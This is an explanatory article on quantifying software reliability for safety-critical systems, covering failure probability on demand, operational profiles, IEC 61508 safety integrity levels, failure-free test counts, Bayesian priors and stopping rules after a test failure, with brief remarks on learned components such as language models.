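# Putting a trusted number on software reliability, for conventional and learned components

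## What a failure probability says about software

Software reliability is the probability that a program delivers its required service, under stated conditions of use, for a stated time or number of occasions. Engineers who build reactors, aircraft and railways need a figure for it because they calculate the risk of a whole system from the failure frequencies of its parts, which now include software. For a relay or a valve, they get the figure from the records of many identical units that wear, corrode and break. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from flaws in its design, which every copy shares. An assessor therefore has to infer the number from tests, field use, evidence about how the developers worked, and comparison with earlier versions. Assessors now face the same task with learned components, such as image classifiers and language models, whose behaviour developers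 fit to data instead of writing it from a specification.

### Faults, failures and chance

A fault is a defect in the design or code, and a failure is an occasion on which the component does not deliver the required service. A fault causes a failure only when some input or internal state of the program activates it. For example, a shutdown program for a chemical plant might compare two pressure readings and, because of a coding error, do nothing when they are exactly equal. The fault is present from installation, but the program fails only when the pressure climbs and the two readings match exactly, which may take a week or forty years.

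Probability applies even to a deterministic program, which gives the same answer to the same input every time, because nobody knows when an input that makes it fail will next turn up. That depends on the world outside the program. Engineers call hardware breakdowns "random" failures and design-caused ones "systematic", a distinction that Littlewood (2000) calls very misleading in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Only the step from fault to failure is systematic: a program that failed once on a certain input will fail on it again until somebody removes the fault. Littlewood adds that even this repeatability is often theoretical, since a failure may depend on what other programs on the same computer were doing at that moment.

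A little notation makes the point exact. Call each occasion on which the component has to act a demand. The operational profile is the probability distribution of demands in real use, and Q(x) is the probability it gives to demand x. Let ω(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is then

pfd = Σ Q(x) ω(x),

summed over all possible demands. Every ω(x) is fixed, and all the chance comes in through Q. If exactly equal readings make up one demand in 5,000, and the program has no other fault, its pfd is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Install the identical code at a plant with coarser sensors, where the readings agree on one demand in fifty, and the pfd becomes 0.02, though nobody has touched a line. So a pfd belongs to a program in a particular use. Littlewood's example is operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and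 in 2000 he knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

Counting a program's faults is no substitute for estimating its failure probability. Littlewood reproduces an analysis of problem reports from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A program with dozens of these faults could fail less often than a program with one fault in code that runs often.

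### How sure the assessor is

The assessor does not know ω either, because the developers would repair the program if they knew which inputs made it fail. The pfd measures uncertainty about when a triggering input will arrive. Since the assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure, the value of the pfd is also uncertain, and confidence expresses how strongly the evidence supports a bound on it.

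Suppose the shutdown program has handled 4,600 demands, drawn at random from its operational profile, without a failure. If its true pfd were 10⁻³, a run that long without a failure would happen only about one time in a hundred, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 4,600 times is about 0.01. The assessor can therefore claim a pfd below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. The same run also supports a claim that the pfd is below about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, but with only 95% confidence. If the run had stopped at 3,000 demands, the assessor could have claimed a pfd below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the standard IEC 61508 that includes these pairings of test length and confidence.

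In the claim "below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence", 10⁻³ is a bound on the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd), and 99% is how strongly the evidence supports that bound. Further testing without failures raises the confidence but doesn't change the program. The claim doesn't mean that the program works 99% of the time. A program with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ works on 99.9% of demands, and the pfd of the program under test may be far lower.

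A component can also be extremely reliable before anyone has the evidence to show it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. That record was established over years of service. The paper concludes that, for the most demanding requirements, nobody could have justified such a figure before a system went into use with the methods of the time.

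### Choosing the measure

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) suits equipment that stands idle until something else goes wrong. For example, the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a software-based protection system that must shut the reactor down when conditions become unsafe. Littlewood gives the system's required pfd as 10⁻³, or one failure in a thousand demands.

Flight-control software runs continuously during a flight, so there are no separate demands to count. The natural measure of its reliability is a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. For a task with a definite length, such as a single flight, engineers may prefer the probability of completing it without a failure. If the failure rate λ is constant, that probability for a flight of t hours is e^(−λt). At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a ten-hour flight has about one chance in a hundred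 million of a failure.

In practice, the failure rate varies. Littlewood and Strigini point out that safety-related failures of flight-control electronics are most likely at take-off and landing, so a requirement per flight may make more sense than one per hour. An hourly average does not show the difference between an aircraft that lands six times a day and one that lands once.

Sometimes the relevant measure is how long a service is down. A key computer system in a planned American air traffic control network was allowed to be down for no more than about three seconds a year. Such a total doesn't show how often outages occur or how long each one lasts. Littlewood and Strigini remark that frequent short outages are probably more dangerous to air traffic than rare long ones.

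### From tolerable risk to a target for one component

Reliability targets for software come from the level of risk that society, usually through a regulator, decides to accept from the whole installation. Analysts build a model of the installation in which the reliability of each computer is a parameter. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the model needs the probability of each way the computer can fail and the probability that each of these failures leads to an accident.

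Suppose the chemical plant's regulator will accept one explosion in 20,000 years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and the pressure reaches a dangerous level once in ten years. If every missed shutdown ends in an explosion, the shutdown function may miss at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of its demands. If the operators would catch nine out of ten misses by hand, the limit rises to 5 × 10⁻³.

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such targets into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The pfd column below gives the targets for functions with no more than one demand a year, and the hourly column gives those for functions that act more often or continuously.

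| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A year has 8,760 hours, so each hourly figure, added up over a year, is close to the pfd in the other column. The number of failure-free tests needed to support each band is calculated statistically and grows tenfold from one level to the next.

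The plant's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴ falls in SIL 3, and the relaxed limit in SIL 2. Both limits apply to the whole safety function, including the sensors, valves and computer. If the sensors and valves account for 3 × 10⁻⁴ of the stricter limit, 2 × 10⁻⁴ is left for the software. The program with the equal-readings slip would just meet that target at the plant with fine sensors, but at the other plant its failure probability would be a hundred times too high.

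The table also limits how low a target can be. In a draft of the standard's next edition, IEC (2025) keeps 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest targets for a single safety-related system, because it considers these limits to be what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Simple systems may do better. Some industries have still asked for lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains with a requirement of 10⁻¹² failures per hour, a thousandth of the table's lowest hourly target.

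### The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour

The best-known target of this kind comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure condition in a transport aircraft must occur less than once in 10⁹ hours of operation. For one aircraft the number looks absurd, since 10⁹ hours is about 114,000 years of uninterrupted flying. It looks different for a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini report that a system which just met the requirement would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The calculation works if each aircraft flies some 3,300 hours a year:

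1,000 aircraft × 30 years × 3,300 hours ≈ 10⁸ hours, and 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.1.

An aircraft carries many critical systems. If ten of them are at this level and fail independently, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the fleet's lifetime is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore think the requirement is reasonable to set, even though they put it several orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could demonstrate for complex software. They also note that the official figure excludes software faults.

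### Neighbouring ideas

Safety, security and benchmark accuracy are often confused with reliability. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. A shutdown program that keeps halting the plant for no reason is unreliable but may hurt nobody. Security concerns an adversary who picks the inputs, so a fault that ordinary use would activate once in a century can cause a failure at every attempt. Benchmark accuracy is the share of right answers on a fixed set of items that someone selected. It gives a pfd only if those items match the operational profile and every wrong answer counts as a failure.

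### Two standards, two positions

Standards bodies disagree about whether to quantify software reliability. IEC accepts statistical evidence. According to Daniels and Tudor, the software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4. An informative, non-binding annex explains how to count existing software's record of failure-free use as evidence.

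Under the aviation standard DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011, developers instead assign software to a level according to how serious its failure would be, and a higher level demands more rigorous development and checking. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's statement that reaching a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Safety analysts may not use the levels as they use hardware failure rates. RTCA also declined to give guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, such as the rate at which developers find defects, because it did not trust the results. Daniels and Tudor take this as a rejection of software reliability statistics in general and welcome it, though the dispute is still open. The passage they quote is narrower, because it concerns predictions from development data and does not mention tests drawn from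 the operational profile.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that when engineers quantify a system's other risks, it is unreasonable to exempt the software. IEC's position is less settled than its table of bands suggests. In its 2025 draft, IEC admits that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", yet it still lets developers claim that a function meets its numerical target. Under the 2010 edition, developers may treat the target as met if they have satisfied all the standard's requirements. A SIL on a certificate can therefore reflect how carefully people built something, without any measurement of how often it fails.

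The third edition of IEC 61508 had not appeared by early December 2026. IEC registered the final text of the software part for formal approval on 1 June. Voting closed on 13 November, and IEC still listed the part as in development. The 61508 Association is an industry group whose members help revise the standard, and its *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

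The new text still includes statistical evidence. IEC (2025) kept statistical testing and field experience in the draft catalogue of techniques, and IEC has since revised the annex on software with a record of use, adding explanations and examples. The revision also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" of its elements, a grade for how well their development guards against design faults. IEC has clarified the standard's scope for artificial intelligence but leaves the methods to outside guidance.

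## Stating the claim: what counts as a failure, a demand and normal use

An assessor cannot test the claim that a program's pfd is below 10⁻³ without knowing which copy of the program it covers, what one demand is and which kinds of misbehaviour count as failures. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) advise customers and suppliers to agree in writing on the operational profile and the required reliability. Otherwise they may argue over software that proved unreliable only because the customer used it in a way the supplier had not expected.

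The table sets out a complete claim for an imaginary nuclear reactor. The reactor's software must "trip" it, meaning drop the control rods, when pressure, temperature or coolant flow crosses a safety limit.

| Part of the claim | Reactor shutdown software |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Release 4.2 as installed, on the plant's own processors, with this plant's trip limits |
| Demand | One event that takes the plant past a trip limit, from 60 seconds before the crossing to 5 seconds after it |
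| Reset | A fresh start for each test, from a memory state saved at a random moment of a long run |
| Failure | No trip signal within half a second of the crossing |
| Less severe failure | A trip without cause, with its own limit per year |
| Oracle | Comparison of the trip signal with the moment of crossing in a plant simulator |
| Operational profile | The kinds of event that cause demands at this reactor, with their frequencies |
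| Bound and confidence | pfd below 10⁻³, with 99% confidence |

### Version, demand, failure and oracle

The claim covers a single version because any change may bring in new faults. In *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, Tal, McCollin and Bendell restart the test count from zero after every fix because they regard the repaired program as a different product. Strigini and Littlewood warn that even code testers add to record what the program is doing may slow part of the program and so prevent a timing failure that would happen without it. One remedy is to leave the recording code in place when the software goes into service.

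A demand on the reactor software is a whole event, because the program reads its sensors many times a second and may react to a trend. Tal and colleagues draw the values, order, timing and total length of each test demand at random. With 20 sensors read ten times a second for 65 seconds, one demand consists of 13,000 numbers.

The contents of the program's memory when the event begins also affect the outcome. Testers who restart the program with a clean memory each time will miss a fault that appears only after a counter has been running for 50 days. Starting tests from memory states saved during long runs can expose such faults, and resetting the memory before each test keeps one test from affecting the next.

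Under the table's definition, a trip that comes two seconds late is a failure, even though the rods do fall. A needless trip is a less severe failure that can happen at any time, so its limit is stated as a rate. Strigini and Littlewood note that most alarm systems have both kinds of limit. Without the limit on needless trips, a supplier could meet the pfd target with a program that shuts the reactor down at the slightest disturbance.

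The oracle in the table relies on the simulated plant, so it checks whether the reactor would have been safe. An oracle that checked the program only against its written design would pass a program that correctly followed a mistaken design.

### Building the operational profile

Musa (1993), at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a systematic method for building profiles in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. He proposed dividing development effort and tests among a program's functions according to how often people use them. The first step, according to *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), is to identify who or what starts each operation, which may be a type of user, an external system or the system itself. The finished profile lists every operation with its probability. In Musa's (1999) example of a telephone service, 18% of operations are answered voice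 calls, 17% are unanswered voice calls, and 15% are fax calls.

At the reactor, demands start with a breakdown in the plant, a disturbance on the electricity grid or an operator's mistake. The best evidence about these demands is a record of real ones. If an older shutdown system is already running, testers can feed its recorded sensor readings to the new software and compare how the two systems respond. But shutdown demands are rare. Strigini and Littlewood imagine a plant that has had only ten since it opened, far too few to support a strong claim. They would still run all ten, in case the artificial tests lack some feature of the real plant.

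Most test demands therefore have to come from a simulator, which combines the physics of the plant with random disturbances. Failure records for pumps and valves at other plants can supply frequencies for events that this plant has never had. Simulated demands can still differ from real ones. If the simulator runs slower than real time, for example, messages that would reach the program together in the plant may arrive one by one.

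Expert judgement fills in what records and analysis leave out. Strigini and Littlewood trust it more for physical plant than for software with many human users, who often use new functions in ways nobody foresaw.

Suppose these sources give one demand a year from pump and power failures, and one pipe break in 500 years. Pipe breaks are then 0.2% of demands, or about ten in 5,000 tests. If pipe breaks are far more dangerous than the other events, the assessor should give them a separate, stricter limit, which determines how many pipe-break tests the claim needs.

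The profile also has to describe how inputs are related. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a program that handles hospital patients, of whom 45% are men and 10% are pregnant. A test generator that chooses sex and pregnancy independently will make 4.5% of its patients pregnant men. Temperature and pressure in a reactor are also related, and a good simulator reproduces that relationship.

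Standard statistical tests can show whether the generated demands follow the intended frequencies, but not whether those frequencies are right for the plant. To check that, the operators have to log real demands after installation and compare them with the profile.

### When the frequencies are wrong or unknown

Suppose the reactor software meets two types of demand. In type A every sensor is working, and the software fails with probability 10⁻⁵. In type B one sensor is out of service for maintenance, and the software fails with probability 10⁻². The testers expect maintenance to take about nine hours a year, so they make 0.1% of their test demands type B. The pfd under this profile is

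0.999 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

At the plant, maintenance turns out to take 18 days a year, so 5% of real demands are type B:

0.95 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 10⁻² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴.

The software fails about 25 times as often as it would on the testing profile. The claim of 10⁻³ in the table would still hold, but a claim of 10⁻⁴ would be false, and testing would probably not reveal this. In 5,000 tests on the mistaken profile, only about five demands have a sensor out of service, and the software has about a 90% chance of passing all 5,000, compared with about 8% on the true profile.

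In *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, Wohlin expects a mistaken usage profile to make software look more reliable than it is. Testers concentrate on the parts they expect people to use most, so if they guess wrong, people will use the less-tested parts more than the testers expected.

When the frequencies are uncertain, the assessor can estimate the failure probability for each type of demand and leave the mix open. If b is the share of demands that arrive with a sensor out of service, then

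pfd = (1 − b) × 10⁻⁵ + b × 10⁻².

For any b between 0.1% and 5%, the pfd lies between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. It stays below 10⁻⁴ as long as b is below 0.9%. The assessor could therefore make the claim conditional on maintenance keeping a sensor out of service for no more than about 79 hours a year. This assumes that demands are no more frequent during maintenance than at other times.

If nobody can put a limit on b, the cautious course is to require each type of demand to meet the target separately, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest value. But each type then needs as many tests as the whole claim would otherwise have needed.

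Small errors in the operational profile matter more as the target gets stricter. Suppose one demand in 100,000 is of a kind nobody thought of, and the software always fails on it. That adds 10⁻⁵ to the probability of failure on demand, which is 1% of a 10⁻³ target but ten times a 10⁻⁶ target.

A profile averaged over many sites can also mislead. Strigini and Littlewood call the average profile useless for a safety system in a plant that needs its own licence. How far evidence from one plant can support a claim about another is a separate problem.

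### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Much testing aims instead to find faults so that developers can remove them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares it to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the hardest manoeuvres. Operational testing is more like the driving exam. Testers looking for faults pick extreme values and unusual sequences, so the share of their tests that fail does not show how often the program will fail in use.

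The number of faults found is also a poor measure of progress. The classic example, which Zhao recounts from Adams's 1984 study of nine large software products, is the IBM faults that each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Such a fault is found only because so many customers run the same product. On 5,000 machines, it causes about one failure a year.

Zhao calculates how much repairs lower the failure rate. Removing 100 faults that each cause a failure every 5,000 years lowers it by 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

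Operational testing tends to find the most troublesome faults first, because a fault is as likely to show up in a test as it is to cause a failure in use. Some specialists have long considered it an inefficient way to find faults. Strigini and Littlewood reply that some studies found it quite efficient, and that an AT&T programme that included it reportedly cut customers' problem reports by a factor of ten. They concede that the evidence comparing methods is thin.

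They also mention a synchronisation fault that delayed the first launch of the Space Shuttle and had a more than 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on each mission. Running 300 realistic simulated missions would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it.

### Making difficult tests count

Testers can concentrate on difficult demands and still estimate the pfd, provided they correct for that emphasis. In an example from Strigini and Littlewood, the program fails one time in ten on a class of demands that makes up 1% of use and never fails on anything else, so its pfd is 10⁻³. For the reactor, this class could be the demands that arise during start-up.

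A tester who runs 1,000 demands in their natural proportions includes ten from start-up and expects one failure, but has a 35% chance of seeing none and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. If 100 of the 1,000 demands are from start-up instead, the tester expects ten failures and has a 90% chance of seeing between 6 and 15. The extra failures also give the developers more cases to diagnose.

The raw result, ten failures in 1,000 tests, is ten times too high. To correct it, the tester weights each failure by the demand's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the tests. For start-up demands the weight is 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.1, so ten failures count as one, and the estimate is 1 ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻³.

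In general, let T(x) be the probability of demand x in the tests, while Q(x) is still its probability in use and ω(x) still marks the failures with a 1. After n tests on demands x₁ to xₙ, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ [Q(xᵢ) / T(xᵢ)] ω(xᵢ).

The average value of each term is Σ T(x) × [Q(x) / T(x)] × ω(x). T(x) cancels and leaves Σ Q(x) ω(x), which is the pfd.

Statisticians call this method importance sampling. It works only if the tester knows both probabilities and gives every demand that could cause a failure some chance of selection. A test that an engineer picks by hand has no known T(x), so it can reveal a fault but cannot be used in the estimate. Strigini and Littlewood would leave such tests out of the calculation or, to be cautious, count only the ones that fail.

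The method also depends on a good guess about where the program is weak. If the start-up code is sound and the fault lies elsewhere, the tester has taken tests away from the faulty code. Strigini and Littlewood warn that many widely accepted hunches of this kind have proved misleading. They suggest that it may be best to keep the natural proportions when careful development leads everyone to expect no failures.

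### An oracle that misses failures

If the oracle overlooks 10% of failures, the tests measure only 0.9 times the pfd. Strigini and Littlewood call the probability that an oracle flags a failure its coverage, O, and replace the pfd with O × pfd in the calculation. If the oracle flags nine failures in 10,000 tests, the raw estimate is 9 × 10⁻⁴, and dividing by 0.9 gives a corrected estimate of 10⁻³.

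A run without any flagged failures needs the same correction. At full coverage, 4,600 such tests support a claim that the failure probability is at most 10⁻³, with 99% confidence. If coverage is 90%, that limit rises to 1.1 × 10⁻³, and the tester needs about 5,100 tests to claim 10⁻³.

That is a modest burden, but the calculation assumes the assessor knows the oracle's coverage. Suppose the reactor software's only fault makes some trips late, and the oracle checks whether a trip occurs but not when. Its coverage for this program is zero, and the program will pass however many tests the assessor runs. Nobody can measure an oracle's coverage of undiscovered faults, so a figure such as 90% is partly a judgement. Judging is harder still for language models because, as Zhao points out, some requirements are subjective and the human or model judges make mistakes.

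False alarms are easier to deal with, since an engineer can examine each flagged test and discard the mistaken ones. Strigini and Littlewood would accept a few of them in return for stricter checks. They worry more about a misunderstanding of the plant that affects both the simulator and the software's requirements. If engineers have misjudged how fast pressure can rise, the simulator may never produce the event that the software cannot handle.

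## How many tests without a failure support a number

Once the demands, the profile and the oracle are settled, the assessor can start testing. For safety software, the assessor usually fixes the number of tests in advance and accepts the program only if it passes them all. That number comes from a short calculation that assumes the tests are independent.

### The bound from a clean run

A program with failure probability p passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the assessor wants to claim that p is below a bound p₀, and will tolerate a chance α of passing a program that sits exactly on that bound. The run must then be long enough that

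(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α ÷ ln(1 − p₀).

The confidence is 1 − α. A program with a failure probability above p₀ has an even smaller chance of passing. For a bound of 10⁻² and 95% confidence, the division ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 gives 298.07, so the assessor needs 299 tests without a failure.

| Bound on the pfd | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 29 | 44 |
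| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |

When p₀ is small, ln(1 − p₀) is very close to −p₀, so n is about 3 ÷ p₀ at 95% confidence and 4.6 ÷ p₀ at 99%. Raising the confidence level adds few tests compared with tightening the bound. *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen, 1997), a report for Finland's nuclear regulator, gives about 6,900 failure-free tests for a bound of 10⁻³ at 99.9% confidence, and about 9,200 at 99.99%. A bound of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes 46,050.

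A program has to be far better than its target to have a good chance of passing. In a test of 4,603 demands, a program with a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴, half the permitted value, passes only about 10% of the time. A program with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ passes 63% of the time, and one with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ passes about 95% of the time.

The 99% confidence describes the test procedure, but it is easily mistaken for the probability that a program that passes meets the target. If a supplier submitted 1,000 programs that all had a probability of failure on demand just above the 10⁻³ target, about ten would still pass.

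For software that runs continuously, the chance of no failure in t hours at a constant failure rate λ is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to α at the bound λ₀ gives

t = −ln α ÷ λ₀.

A bound of 10⁻³ failures per hour therefore takes 2,996 clean hours at 95% confidence and 4,605 at 99%.

### The table in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 lists the failure-free history that existing software needs for each safety integrity level. The figures below come from the copy in Daniels and Tudor, with one correction.

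| Level | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |

In Daniels and Tudor's copy, the last entry for SIL 1, at 99% confidence, is 4.6 × 10⁵ hours. That must be a misprint, because it is fewer hours than the entry for 95% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a general rule of 4.6 × 10ˣ failure-free hours for a failure rate of 10⁻ˣ per hour. SIL 1 ends at 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, so the entry should be 4.6 × 10⁶ hours.

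The table's figures are for the stricter end of each band. SIL 2 covers pfds from 10⁻³ to 10⁻², and 4,600 demands without a failure support a pfd below 10⁻³, where SIL 3 begins. Only 459 are needed to support a pfd below 10⁻², the upper limit for SIL 2. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the looser end, and its figures for every level are a tenth of those in Annex D.

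The choice can decide a case. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 10⁸ hours without a failure. At the looser end of the band, 4.6 × 10⁷ hours are enough for 99% confidence, and the client has twice that. Under Annex D the client would need 3 × 10⁸ hours even for 95%, and falls well short. (Ladkin and Littlewood would turn the claim down anyway, because they doubt that future inputs will match the logged ones.)

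Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 sets no explicit numerical target for software, but he and Littlewood hold that the software inherits one from the safety function it serves. They know of very few projects that have demonstrated to an assessor that their software meets this target, though they think doing so should be routine.

### Starting from a belief about the program

To get a probability that this particular program meets its target, the assessor has to start with a belief about it. In Bayesian statistics that belief is the prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the pfd. The assessor multiplies the prior at each value by the probability of the observed test results given that value, then rescales the product to total 1, which gives the posterior distribution.

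The calculation is simplest with a Beta prior, whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

The assessor picks positive numbers a and b to fit the belief, and the average pfd is then a ÷ (a + b). After r failures in n tests, the posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters a + r and b + n − r. Its average is (a + r) ÷ (a + b + n).

With a = b = 1 the prior is flat, so every pfd from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n clean tests, the probability that the pfd lies below p₀ is 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹. This is almost the same as the earlier formula, so 4,602 clean tests, one fewer than before, give a 99% probability that the pfd is below 10⁻³. The average pfd is then 1 ÷ 4,604, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴.

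A flat prior is pessimistic for carefully built software, because it puts a 90% probability on the program failing more than one demand in ten. An assessor with reason to trust the software more might choose a = 1 and b = 1,000, which has the same effect as having already run 999 tests without a failure. For a bound of 10⁻³, that cuts the requirement from 4,602 tests to 3,603. For 10⁻⁵ it makes little difference, cutting the requirement from 460,514 to 459,515.

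The matching prior for a failure rate λ is a Gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) and average a ÷ b. After r failures in t hours, a becomes a + r and b becomes b + t. An assessor who starts with a = 2 and b = 10,000 hours expects 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. After 20,000 hours without a failure, the expected rate falls to 2 ÷ 30,000, or about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

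Littlewood and Strigini used this method to find out how much an assessor with no prior knowledge learns from a clean run. They gave every failure rate the same weight beforehand. After t₀ clean hours, the posterior density is t₀e^(−λt₀). If λ were known, the chance of surviving another t hours would be e^(−λt). Averaging that over the posterior gives

∫ e^(−λt) t₀ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t),

with the integral running over all λ from zero upwards. When t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000, one chance in ten of lasting 9,000 and about one in a thousand of lasting a million. To reach even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours, the assessor must first watch 10⁹ clean hours.

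Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is rather unrealistic. They could not use the more usual way to represent ignorance, a Gamma prior with a and b both close to zero, because it gives no usable prediction when the test produces no failures. Another common choice, a = ½ with b close to zero, does work, and gives even odds of surviving another 3t₀ hours. So the choice of how to represent ignorance might change the answer by a factor of three, while feasible tests fall short of the strictest requirements by a factor of thousands or more.

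To close that gap, an assessor needs strong evidence from somewhere other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. A Gamma prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 leads to that conclusion, but it already gives the program a 45.8% chance before the test. A prior with a = 0.5 and b = 332,333 also leads there, starting from 49.9%. In both cases nearly all the confidence comes from the prior, which the other evidence must justify.

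### When a test fails

Suppose the reactor's shutdown software fails on test 1,000 of a planned 4,602. If the developers don't fix the fault and testing continues, the results could still support the target reliability figure. Starting from a flat prior, the assessor needs 6,635 tests in total if one fails, 8,402 if two fail and 18,778 if nine fail.

In practice nobody would license a reactor system with a known fault, so the developers have to remove it. The repair may make the program worse, so the cautious course is to restart the count, as Tal and colleagues do, and require 4,602 tests of the repaired program without a failure. Korhonen and colleagues call this the Parnas method, after the computer scientist David Parnas. Daniels and Tudor agree with it. They would trust software that ran for 10,000 hours without failing, but would expect more failures from software that failed ten times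 in those hours, even after ten faults were fixed.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that restarting the tests after a failure can be too lenient, because it discards the evidence of the failure along with that of the earlier successes. An early failure may be a sign of careless work or of a program too complex to get right. They add that any program retested often enough will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs it. A program with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ has about even odds of passing at least once in 69 attempts.

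Two proposed rules take into account the test results from before a failure. Under the first, the assessor still requires a 99% probability that the pfd is below 10⁻³, and counts all tests and failures. One failure raises the total number of tests required to 6,635, so a program that failed on test 1,000 needs another 5,635 tests without a failure after the repair. A program that failed on the last test originally required needs only 2,033 more, less than half the original number.

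The second rule requires a high probability of no failures over a set number of future demands. With a flat prior, 4,602 tests without a failure give a 99% probability of no failures in the next 46 demands, so both rules start with the same number of tests. After one failure, the second rule requires 9,229 tests in total.

| First failure on test | Further clean tests if the count restarts | First rule: bound on the pfd | Second rule: next 46 demands |
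|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

The rules diverge because they depend on different features of the posterior. The first depends only on the probability that the pfd exceeds 10⁻³, which is 1% both after 4,602 tests without a failure and after 6,635 tests with one. The second uses the chance of surviving 46 demands, which depends mostly on the average pfd. That average is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ after the failure-free tests and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ after the tests with one failure. Bringing it back down takes about twice as many tests in total as the original 4,602, and each further failure adds roughly another 4,600.

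Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule for safety-critical systems, partly because people care whether the system will fail during its life. After the original clean test, with a flat prior, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands is still about 18%. They call it dangerously misleading to treat a program as if its pfd were 10⁻³ merely because the assessor is 99% sure it is no higher, since the remaining 1% of probability could lie anywhere above that value.

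Both rules assume that a repair leaves the pfd unchanged. The paper defends giving no credit for the repair, since the fault removed may have contributed almost nothing to the failure probability. It also admits that its model does not allow for a repair that raises the pfd. The second rule offers some protection against this, because it always requires more than 4,602 clean tests of the repaired version, at least as many as a wholly unknown program would need.

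The order of the tests can matter too. In the reactor project behind this work, it was convenient to run the demands in batches, such as all the pipe breaks together. A tester who stops at the first failure in such a sequence doesn't know when that failure would have occurred in a random order. Littlewood and Wright would therefore finish all 4,602 tests before counting failures. Under their first rule, one failure then requires 2,033 more tests, and a second failure during those tests requires another 1,767.

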